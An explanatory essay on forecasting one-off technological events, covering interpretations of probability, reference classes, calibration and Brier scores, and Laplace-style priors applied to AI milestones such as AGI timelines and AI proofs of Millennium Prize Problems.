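# Forecasting technological progress without repeated trials: reference classes and calibration

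## What it means to forecast an event that happens once

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technology will arrive, how well it will perform or how widely people will use it. Governments, companies and researchers rely on these estimates to decide what to fund, build or regulate. Forecasters often state them as probabilities, such as a 30% chance that a certain kind of machine will exist by a certain year. Weather forecasters do the same, but they forecast rain on many days, so anyone can count how often it followed a forecast of 30%. A technology arrives for the first time only once, and nobody can rerun the preceding years to count how often it would have arrived by the forecast date.

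In October 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which concerns the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, chose these seven mathematics problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. To count, the AI system's proof must also appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The combined forecast of the first 18 people to answer gave a 26.8% probability to a date before 2030 and 6.7% to a date after January 2070, with a median of August 2035.

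By contrast, a weather forecast might give a 30% chance of showers on Tuesday. Marsh (2007), in *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, explains for the US National Weather Service that the number is the chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain at a particular point over a stated period, usually twelve hours. By Tuesday evening, a rain gauge has shown whether that much rain fell, and the forecaster is already working on Wednesday's forecast.

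The mathematics question is much harder to settle. In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but "not without controversy". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists had certified an AI-assisted proof of another prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, but that nobody outside the team behind a Navier–Stokes claim had yet checked it. A proof on a company's website does not meet the terms of the Metaculus question, even if the proof is correct. Someone also has to decide whether the system was "operating independently".

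### Events, thresholds and values

Questions about technology come in three forms. A dated-event question is about whether something happens by a deadline, such as the proof being published before 2030. The other two concern an indicator, which is a quantity measured over time, such as a benchmark score or a cost. A threshold question is about when the indicator first passes a stated level, and a value question is about its level on a given date.

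*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whose authors include Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, provides an example of a value question. It reports forecasts from LEAP, a panel of 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to account for 7% of US electricity use by 2030, about seven times the level when they made the forecasts. The corresponding threshold question is whether the share will pass 7% by 2030. A forecaster whose median for 2030 is 7% should give that at least an even chance, since the share could also pass 7% early and fall back.

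Forecasting when an event such as a mathematical proof will happen takes more work, because nothing directly measures how close anyone is to a proof. A forecaster can use an indirect indicator, such as the best AI score on a set of hard mathematics problems, but must then guess what score corresponds to solving a prize problem, and that guess adds its own error.

Mixing up the forms can produce a wrong number. LEAP also asked its members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI's advance. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, at first published the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" can also be nearly sure that most of the panel will not. The institute revised its report after criticism that the pseudonymous writer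 titotal set out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

### Two readings of "30%"

People disagree about what a probability means even in a rain forecast. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid describes a survey in which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Some thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Amsterdam thought it indicated how much rain would fall.

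On the frequency reading, which is standard in meteorology, a 30% chance of rain means that rain falls on three in ten of the days that follow weather like today's. The past days with similar weather form a reference class, a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand, and three in ten is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome within that class. If the class holds only a single event, the frequency can only be 0 or 1, as it is for heads when a coin is tossed once, whatever the coin's bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who defined probability through infinite sequences of trials, accepted this consequence and held that a single person's probability of death "has no meaning at all for us". Others imagine the whole history of the world running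 many times over, which Dawid finds closer to science fiction than to science, since nobody can observe the other runs. The forecaster can instead place the event among others that resemble it, such as the solving of the seven prize problems, one of which mathematicians had solved by 2024. But every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies (the reference class problem), and the frequency reading alone provides no way to choose among them.

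On the degree-of-belief reading, 30% measures how confident a particular person is, given what she knows. The usual illustration is a bet in which she would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and would sell the ticket at the same price. This reading can apply to an event that happens only once, as when President Obama called Osama bin Laden's presence in the house that American troops raided in 2011 "a 55/45 situation". But it provides no standard for telling good numbers from bad ones. The laws of probability require only that a person's beliefs fit together. Someone who gives 27% to a proof before 2030 must give 73% to no such proof, but 90% and 10% fit together equally well. The outcome of a single event doesn't settle much either. Bin Laden was there, so someone who had said 95% on a whim would now look better than Obama. One remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia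 of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey, is to evaluate the habit behind the belief. If a man infers from a toadstool's yellow colour that it is unwholesome, the best confidence for him to have is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are. This approach uses frequencies to test the method that produced the number.

### When a group's frequency applies to one member

Both readings ultimately need frequencies, so the forecaster must know when the frequency in a group is a fair guide to one of its members. The familiar condition is independence, which means that no event changes the probability of another. This assumption is stronger than it looks because, as Dawid points out, a person who regards the tosses of an unfamiliar coin as strictly independent cannot learn from them. After 75 heads in the first 100 tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss would be the same as it was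 at the start.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence with a fixed probability. Events are exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in any order. Suppose an urn holds one red and one green ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red then green is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the chance of green then red is also 1/6, so the order makes no difference. But drawing a red ball first raises the chance of red on the second draw from 1/2 to 2/3, so the draws are not independent.

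Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that someone who regards a long series of events as exchangeable must expect their frequency to settle at some value, and that if she learned only that value, she should use it as her probability for each event.

A group's rate is the right forecast for each member only if the forecaster knows nothing that distinguishes them. Dawid imagines a group of students taking an examination. An observer who knows nothing about the individual students can treat them as exchangeable and use the group's failure rate for each one. Once the observer learns that one student, Karl, is particularly bright, that rate is no longer right for him. Technology forecasters nearly always have this kind of specific knowledge. For example, the seven Millennium Prize Problems are not interchangeable to anyone who knows some mathematics.

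### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events given 70%, about 70% occur. To measure departures from it, Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, sort forecasts into groups by their stated probability and compute

$$CE = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{T}\,\lvert M_i - f_i\rvert$$

where T is the number of forecasts, N_i the number in group i, M_i the probability stated in that group and f_i the frequency with which its events occurred. Sharpness is a different property: how far forecasts move away from the base rate towards 0 or 1.

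The Brier score depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Here are three invented forecasters on the same ten questions, four of which turned out "yes", with the squared errors in brackets.

| Questions | Outcome | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | no | 20% (0.04) | 40% (0.16) | 10% (0.01) |
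| 5 | yes | 20% (0.64) | 40% (0.36) | 10% (0.81) |
| 6 to 8 | yes | 60% (0.16) | 40% (0.36) | 90% (0.01) |
| 9 and 10 | no | 60% (0.36) | 40% (0.16) | 90% (0.81) |
| Brier score | | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Calibration error | | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Ada gave five events a 20% chance, and one happened. She gave the other five a 60% chance, and three happened, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben is too, because he gave every event the base rate of 40%, but his forecasts don't show which events were more likely. Ada's better score comes entirely from separating the more likely events from the less likely ones. Cleo separated them just as well as Ada and was the sharpest of the three, but she scored worst because her probabilities were much more extreme than the rates at which the events happened.

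Grünwald (2016) observes in *Safe Probability* that a forecaster in the Netherlands who announced a 50% chance of rain every day of the year would be roughly calibrated but not very useful. Dawid adds that if it rained on exactly every second day, the same forecaster would still be calibrated despite missing an obvious pattern.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability she believes. Someone who believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 if she states 30%, 0.25 if she states 50%, and 0.30 if she states zero.

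Ten forecasts are very few, though. Even if Ada's probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, the share of events that happened would have been exactly 20% in one group and 60% in the other only about 14% of the time.

### How technology differs from repeated trials

A first AI proof of a prize problem can happen only once, so each deadline yields a single "yes" or "no" and no further trials. It takes about 84 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time, because at that number chance variation (two standard errors) shrinks to ten percentage points. The forecaster has to find those questions among other events.

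The process that produces the events also changes. If a coin wears down with use and leans more and more towards heads, the order of the tosses matters, so the tosses are not exchangeable. The record of the prize problems up to 2024 comes from human mathematicians. An AI system working on the same problems in 2026 is a different process, and the old frequency may be of little use in predicting its results.

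Many questions also share causes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists forecast cybercrime losses, government restrictions on AI models and several other risks, and they answered many of the questions under specified scenarios of AI progress. This design is sensible because the speed of progress may affect many of the answers at once. In the extreme case, ten events each have a 30% chance and all depend on a single breakthrough, so either all of them happen or none do. A forecaster who correctly says 30% every time will observe a frequency of 0% or 100%. The effective sample size of her ten questions, meaning the number of independent events that would be equally informative, is 1.

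Finally, forecasters learn the answers only years later. A rain forecaster gets sequential feedback, meaning that she learns each outcome before she makes the next forecast and can correct herself. The Metaculus question, by contrast, stays open until 2070. This delay also matters for the theory. Dawid's theorem that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated assumes either such feedback or events whose outcomes have no bearing on one another, and questions about AI often meet neither condition.

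A forecaster first chooses one or more reference classes and finds their base rates. She then turns these into a probability for the case at hand, which is difficult if the event has never happened. If a relevant indicator exists, she extrapolates its trend and estimates the likely error from how far similar extrapolations missed for other technologies. Once enough outcomes are known, she checks her forecasts against them, allowing for how few of the outcomes were independent. On the question about AI and the prize problems, a forecaster starting in 2024 had only one solution from the previous twenty-four years to work from, found by a human.

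## Choosing the reference classes

If a forecaster thinks one solved prize problem in twenty-four years is too little data, she can widen the class. She could add the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, most of which mathematicians have since solved at least in part. She could instead count the mathematics problems already given to AI systems, or past predictions that a computer would soon do something for the first time. An AI proof of a prize problem has something in common with each class, but the classes can have very different base rates.

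### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that nine in ten English people who live in Madeira suffer for it, while nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit. These two frequencies don't determine whether John Smith, who is English and has consumption, should go. If English consumptives make up less than a tenth of each group, all of them may benefit, or none, or any share in between.

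The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defended the frequency interpretation of probability, proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that we use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A doctor who has survival rates for fifty-year-olds and for fifty-year-olds with tuberculosis should use the second rate for a fifty-year-old patient with tuberculosis, because it takes into account more of what the doctor knows.

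But each narrowing also removes cases. A frequency of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 40 independent cases, and 25 points with four. Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine how much precision a forecaster should give up for a closer match, and eventually she runs out of cases. In *Multitudinous outside views*, David Manheim (2020) tries to estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem a better class than North Korean men or Kim's family, and dictators of small countries better still. The best match might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, but Kim is the only member of that class, just as the first AI system to do something is the only member of its class.

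The rule also fails for John Smith, because neither of his classes lies inside the other. Reichenbach held that without statistics for the overlap, no inference is possible and we can only collect more data. Paul Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that we can often still reach a reasonable and informative conclusion. This matters for a first event, because data on the overlap cannot arrive before the event.

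Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that offers any guidance, not only frequentism. The classical interpretation divides the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible ones, but someone must first choose what counts as a case. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on which features belong to the set-up. On the logical interpretation, it depends on which evidence the forecaster includes.

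Hájek argues that a theory of probability as degrees of belief avoids the reference class problem if it requires only that beliefs be consistent, but that such a theory doesn't explain why anyone should act on those beliefs. If it also requires beliefs to fit known frequencies, someone must again choose which frequencies to use. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion, so that a probability is always relative to some condition. John Smith then has one probability as an Englishman and another as a consumptive, and neither is his unconditional probability. Smith still has to decide which one to act on. A forecaster who gives 5% to some AI event "without using a reference class" has made the same kind of choice, because she has decided which facts about AI to take into account.

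### How reference class forecasting works

Psychologists came to reference classes while studying why plans go wrong. In *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries* (2023), Kahneman told the podcaster Joseph Walker about a school textbook on judgement and decision-making that he and several colleagues at the Hebrew University were writing about fifty years earlier. He asked each of them to write down when the group would hand in the finished text, and every answer fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one colleague, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven or eight years. He also thought Kahneman's group was slightly below average. He had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate.

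Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of thinking about such a question. The inside view uses the details of the case, such as the chapters still to write and the people available to write them. The outside view ignores most of those details and uses the statistics of similar cases. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that, if people apply both views with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate.

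Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure with three steps:

1. Identify a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, for example how far final costs exceeded the budgets.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution and adjust its estimate.

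An early use of reference classes, in 2004, was to forecast the cost of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies, which left a base cost of £256 million. Half of the earlier rail projects in the class had exceeded their budgets by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. Reviewers therefore estimated that the project needed a budget of about £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and about £400 million for an 80% chance. The line opened in 2014 at a cost of £776 million. The reviewers' estimates were far too low, but they were closer than the promoters' and allowed a one-in-five chance that the cost would exceed £400 million.

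Conditions for forecasting the cost of rail projects were about as good as they get. Dozens of projects had finished, each with a budget and a final cost, so the error was easy to measure, and people were still building railways in much the same way. The textbook case was weaker because it relied on one man's memory of other groups, but those groups had been doing the same job.

Walker asked Kahneman how to choose a reference class, given that the ideal one for a personal forecast would contain only people identical to the person asking, and so would have a sample size of one. Kahneman said that he was not the expert, and that Flyvbjerg would probably advise using several classes. If their statistics roughly agree, the forecaster has probably got it more or less right. If they don't, she needs to think more. Kahneman was much less hopeful about forecasting the development of AI, and had said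 earlier in the interview that doing so "makes very little sense".

### Classes for advanced AI

People have tried anyway, and the classes they chose lead to very different expectations.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that these technologies transformed the economy over decades because organisations had to change before they could benefit. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and work around them, some forty years after the first power stations. If AI belongs to this class, even very rapid technical progress will take a long time to transform most workplaces. The class helps forecast how fast a technology spreads after its invention, but it provides no base rate for when an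 AI system will first prove a given theorem.

The economist Robin Hanson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a longer stretch of history. He describes the growth of the world economy as a sequence of modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with a roughly steady growth rate about a hundred times that of the one before. If a new mode follows the same pattern, the economy could double in days or weeks instead of years. Hanson called this a weak suggestion, and it rests on only two transitions, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

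Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, objects that so few data points could easily fit a pattern by coincidence, especially if someone selected them with the pattern in mind. He also doubts that any single explanation could connect the transitions. Historians already have a rough explanation for each one, specific to its time and place, so a newly discovered archive from the industrial revolution would not change anyone's view of early farming. A commenter replied that it might, because each transition may have sped up the spread of innovations, for example because denser populations allowed more division of labour. The reply has the right form because it names a mechanism that AI might or might not share. But someone would still have to show that this mechanism drove both transitions, and the commenter admitted that there are too many theories of the industrial revolution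 and too little evidence to test them.

A third approach puts AI forecasts in a reference class of earlier AI forecasts that failed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty for a computer to beat the champion in a match. Cases like this are a reason for caution about confident dates. However, a class that contains only failed predictions has a failure rate of 100% by construction. The forecaster also needs every other prediction people made, including those that came true and those that proved too cautious, and a rule for scoring a machine that arrived thirty years late. Even then, the frequency only measures how well people predict AI. Armstrong considers this a legitimate use of the outside view across very different periods, because it only requires that people be biased in a particular way.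 A record of overoptimism would justify moving a date later, but not concluding that the machine will never arrive.

Manheim adds two classes that he thinks prominent forecasters would choose. He suggests that Hanson would look at supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, would look at a sped-up version of the evolution of intelligence. A class can stop applying to a technology before the forecast comes due. Investors have put enormous sums into AI since Manheim wrote in 2020, so it no longer fits the class he attributed to Hanson.

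### How one exercise produced a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), by Zach Freitas-Groff, is the most thorough attempt to compare several reference classes. It estimates the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every area, will cause human extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff argues that such an event, though unprecedented, loosely fits several classes, while some critics hold that it has no reference class. The classes give estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which he offers as starting points for people to adjust.

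These are his averages for the first fifty years after such a system appears. He gives some estimates more weight than others and averages them in two ways.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and other products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
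| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| New species that are more capable than existing ones | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| All classes combined | 3.8% | 0.03% |

The choice of class affects the estimate most. Using the arithmetic mean, the estimate from new species is more than a thousand times the estimate from known threats. Both classes are defensible. Someone who thinks of AGI as another supposed threat to humanity's survival will start near the top of the table, while someone who thinks of it as a rival intelligence will start near the bottom.

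Defining the species class requires further choices. After humans arrived, about half of all species of megafauna (large animals) died out, as did two-thirds of the genera (the broader groups those species belong to). If humans are the only relevant newcomers, these are the base rates. But Freitas-Groff points out that other apes and monkeys are intelligent too, and as far as he knows, none of them drove other species to extinction. He therefore also divides the human figures by the number of great apes or primates.

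| Newcomers counted | Share of megafauna genera lost, per newcomer | Share of megafauna species lost, per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 67% | 50% |
| Great apes (4 genera, 8 species) | 17% | 6.3% |
| Primates (72 genera, 450 species) | 0.9% | 0.1% |

All six numbers come from the same extinctions, yet the largest is about 600 times the smallest. The difference depends only on which animals count as intelligent newcomers and whether one counts species or genera. The entry for great ape genera, 17%, is about 1 in 6, the top of his overall range. His tables contain estimates well above that and well below 1 in 10,000, so the published range already reflects a judgement about which estimates to take seriously.

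Freitas-Groff must also choose how to measure time. The extinctions took tens of thousands of years. If AGI acts no faster than a biological species, fifty years is too short for a comparable effect, so he multiplies the human-based estimates by zero. If time should instead be measured by the number of computations performed, he reckons fifty years is enough for the whole effect, so he multiplies by one. He gives each assumption half his weight, though neither follows from the fossil record.

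No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate from the inventions class depends on how many chances we count. It is about 5% if we count similar inventions together as one category, and 0.6% if we count each invention separately.

Finally, the result depends on how the estimates are averaged. If one class gives 10% and another gives 0.001%, their arithmetic mean is about 5%, because the larger number dominates. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.1%, because it gives a tenfold difference the same weight at any size. For all the classes together, using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean lowers the answer from 3.8% to 0.03%. A geometric mean is also zero if any estimate is zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest value. This partly explains why the geometric mean in the row for AI systems is larger than the arithmetic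 mean. That row also contains a slip, since his summary gives the highest estimate in the class as 0.10%, which is less than the stated average of 0.14%. He regards this class as uninformative about extinction, and no standard distribution fitted the few deaths in the data.

Some of the choices don't appear in the tables. A reader of the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* asked about other human species, who competed with *Homo sapiens* far more directly than mammoths did. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought our species might have caused the extinction of one of about eighteen others, probably the Neanderthals. He found the evidence too unclear to include, so he gave more weight to the general species class instead.

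By Kahneman's advice, a forecaster whose reference classes disagree by a factor of a thousand should think more about them, not just average them. In the extinction data, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly. The figure was 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer. If suddenness explains this difference, a forecaster should start by asking how suddenly AGI would arrive, which is more useful than asking whether it resembles an ape.

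### The dispute over the outside view

Freitas-Groff concedes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large". In reference class tennis, two people each reject the other's reference class and propose a new one that supports the view they already held. Critics have drawn different conclusions from this.

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), likes reference classes but wants people to stop using the term "outside view". He had heard it applied to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and the feeling that a claim is too weird to be true, among other things. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appears on both his list of things people call the outside view and his list of things they call the inside view. He estimates that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. The term gained its good reputation from studies of actual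 reference classes, and he objects to people using that reputation to support other methods. If someone instead says "this sounds too weird to me" or "I am using this class", other people can ask the right follow-up question. He approves of cases with a real dataset, such as Tom Davidson's four reference classes for transformative AI.

Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. One reviewer argued that people misuse many good words, including "truth", and that asking what someone means is enough. Another thought the two lists reflected a real distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. That seems right, but it doesn't justify the habit Kokotajlo objects to, because nobody has shown that reasoning from patterns is generally better.

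Yudkowsky worried that people would say "reference class" instead and keep picking whichever class gave the answer they wanted. He proposed calling an argument an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. By this test, the Edinburgh tram belongs with other rail projects, since it was no more unusual than they were, but comparing AGI with great apes is an analogy. Another commenter replied that the difference between a reference class and an analogy is one of degree. Even someone who uses earlier years to predict how late she will be with Christmas presents this year must decide whether to use the last ten years or her whole adult life. That is true, but her choice is unlikely to change the answer by a factor of 600.

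Manheim argues that a reference class always depends on a model of how the world works. When he was writing, a Tesla share cost $1,800, and for 90% of the previous year it had cost between $200 and $1,000. Past prices were therefore a useless class for predicting the price in six months. If share prices follow a random walk, with each change independent of the last, the useful class is past price changes. He preferred to forecast from option prices, which reflect what traders expect, and he reports that this easily beat forecasters who built their own models from historical data. He recommends consulting several models, since a forecaster with only one can't see what it leaves out.

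Armstrong goes further and argues that a good enough causal model makes the outside view unnecessary. His example is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Schools rewarded for test scores find ways to raise the scores without teaching more. A central bank that tries to raise GDP by changing interest rates doesn't belong in the same class, because it doesn't reward companies for raising GDP, and no shoe manufacturer would falsify its sales to shift a national statistic. Someone who knew only a list of past failures might expect the bank to fail in the same way, but anyone who understands the mechanism can see the difference and has no need to argue about the reference class.

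Nobody has a model of AI progress as good as that. Where the model is uncertain, the inside view is at least as easy to bend towards a preferred answer as the choice of a reference class. The forecaster chooses which mechanisms to include and what number to assign to each, and readers may find those choices harder to spot than the choice of a class. Manheim gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Forecasters who began with a crude trend for deaths knew that it was crude and allowed for large errors. Some then moved to a proper epidemic model, ran it a hundred times and trusted the narrow range of results. When schools reopened or treatments improved, the model's assumptions failed in ways that none of the runs had covered. Kahneman's textbook group is another example, though nobody in it had a motive to deceive anyone.

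Freitas-Groff argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a table of them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his table, only the megafauna that humans wiped out give an extinction probability well above 50%. Someone who gives a probability that high can still be right, but she has to defend that comparison. Freitas-Groff's modest case for the table holds up better than the claim that outside views are more accurate. The studies that favour the outside view mostly concern cases like the textbook and the tram line, where many similar projects had finished, so they are weak evidence that it will work as well for AGI.

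### A procedure for choosing

A forecaster who makes her choices in a fixed order has less freedom to pick a convenient answer. Suppose she wants to know whether a new kind of AI tool will reach half of all US companies within five years of its release.

She lists the classes before she looks up or calculates any frequency. Her list might include electric motors in factories, personal computers, company websites and earlier business software. If she calculates frequencies as she lists the classes, she is likely to stop adding classes once a number looks right. She should also ask someone who disagrees with her to add to the list.

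She writes next to each class the causal reason its members should resemble the new case. Electric motors, for example, spread slowly because factories needed rebuilding. If the AI tool runs on computers that companies already own and fits into their existing work, that cause is missing, and the class deserves little weight. If companies must reorganise to get any benefit from the tool, electric motors become one of the best classes on the list.

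Then she records the inclusion rule, precisely enough for a stranger to collect the same cases. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* is a good model because it defines a catastrophe as an event that kills 1% of the world's population within a decade, and counts 11. For business software, the rule must include products that failed, because a list of famous products would consist almost entirely of successes and make the base rate far too high. The rule should also define what counts as one case, since three versions of the same program are not three independent pieces of evidence.

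She calculates only at this point, and reports the result for every class on the original list, including those she decided to ignore. She also identifies the choices that change the answer most. If the classes give 10%, 15% and 20%, a forecast of 15% is reasonable. But if they give 1%, 15% and 80%, a forecast of 15% would hide that the answer depends almost entirely on which comparison is right, so she should go back to the causal reasons before settling on a number.

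## Turning a reference class into a probability

When an event has happened in some cases in a reference class, a forecaster can start from its frequency there. For a technology that nobody has built, the frequency over all the years of trying is zero. A forecast of zero would have been wrong about every invention in history, so the forecaster needs a way to estimate a probability above zero from a record of failures.

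### Laplace's rule of succession

The usual method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown probability of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is then the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all these values:

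$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by the chance of n failures in a row gives the probability that the next trial fails after n failures, (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the probability that it succeeds is 1/(n + 2). After s successes in n trials, the chance of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the ordinary frequency after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

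Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted each year after the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the usual starting date for AI research, as one trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. For AGI not to arrive by the end of 2036, sixteen more years must fail:

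$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 0.80$$

That leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036. (Davidson's printed product runs on to 81/82, which is one factor too many, but this barely changes the answer.)

The derivation relies on a fixed probability p, which could be known only from an endless run of years. Zabell (1989), in a history of the rule, considers this appeal to infinity unnecessary and sometimes misleading. In a finite version, an urn holds 80 balls, one for each year from 1957 to 2036, and a white ball stands for a year in which the attempt to build AGI succeeds. Assume that every number of white balls from 0 to 80 is equally likely. If the first 64 balls are black, the chance that the other 16 are black too is again 65/81. This version makes it easier to see that the forecaster started by giving zero white balls the same chance, 1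 in 81, as 40 or 80.

Hardly anyone would accept that assumption for AGI. Before any failures, the rule gives a first-trial probability of 1/2, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. The 64 failures lower the forecast a great deal, but from a starting point that was much too high. A more sensible starting point would also give a lower probability for 2036.

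The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. With two-year trials, the rule gives an 83% chance of AGI in the first ten years of research, and with one-month trials it gives 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. If the decade is one trial, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 11/21, or 52%. The results differ because the calculations start from different prior probabilities. Before any observations, the chance of a quiet decade is 1/2 with a single ten-year trial and 1/11 with ten yearly trials.

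Their solution is to divide time into ever smaller trials until the answer settles at a limit. After S successes in T years, the chance of no success in the next t years is

$$\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-(S+1)}$$

provided that the forecaster did not choose the starting date to coincide with the first success. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 24 years to 2024, for example, so the chance of at least one more solution in the following five years is 1 − (24/29)², or about 32%. This assumes that the process stays the same, so it says little about AI systems.

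For AGI, which has had no successes, the formula gives 1 − 64/80, or 20%. Dividing the 64 yearly trials further makes almost no difference. The formula removes the arbitrary choice of unit but is still optimistic. After a single year of failure, it would have given a 91% chance of success in the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. They recommend using background knowledge to choose a better starting point in that case, as Davidson does.

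### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson treats Laplace's rule as one setting of a more general model with four inputs. The model produces a prior, which is the probability a person starts with before considering some evidence. He calls this prior semi-informative because it uses some background knowledge about how hard AGI might be but ignores how AI systems work or perform.

| Input | What it does | Laplace's rule | Davidson's preference |
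|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | Sets the chance of success before any failure | 1/2 | 1/1000 to 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | Set how much each failure lowers the forecast | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Start date | Decides which failures count | 1956 | mainly 1956 |
| Definition of a trial | Decides how much effort counts as one attempt | one year | an average of three definitions |

Virtual successes are the imaginary successes that the forecaster adds to the record, along with enough imaginary failures to give the right first-trial probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). When v is 1, the factors cancel as they did in Laplace's rule, and the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

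$$1-\frac{N-1+n}{N-1+n+k}$$

Davidson's central choice is N = 300. For the period from 2021 to 2036, n is 64 and k is 16, so the formula gives 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 20% again.

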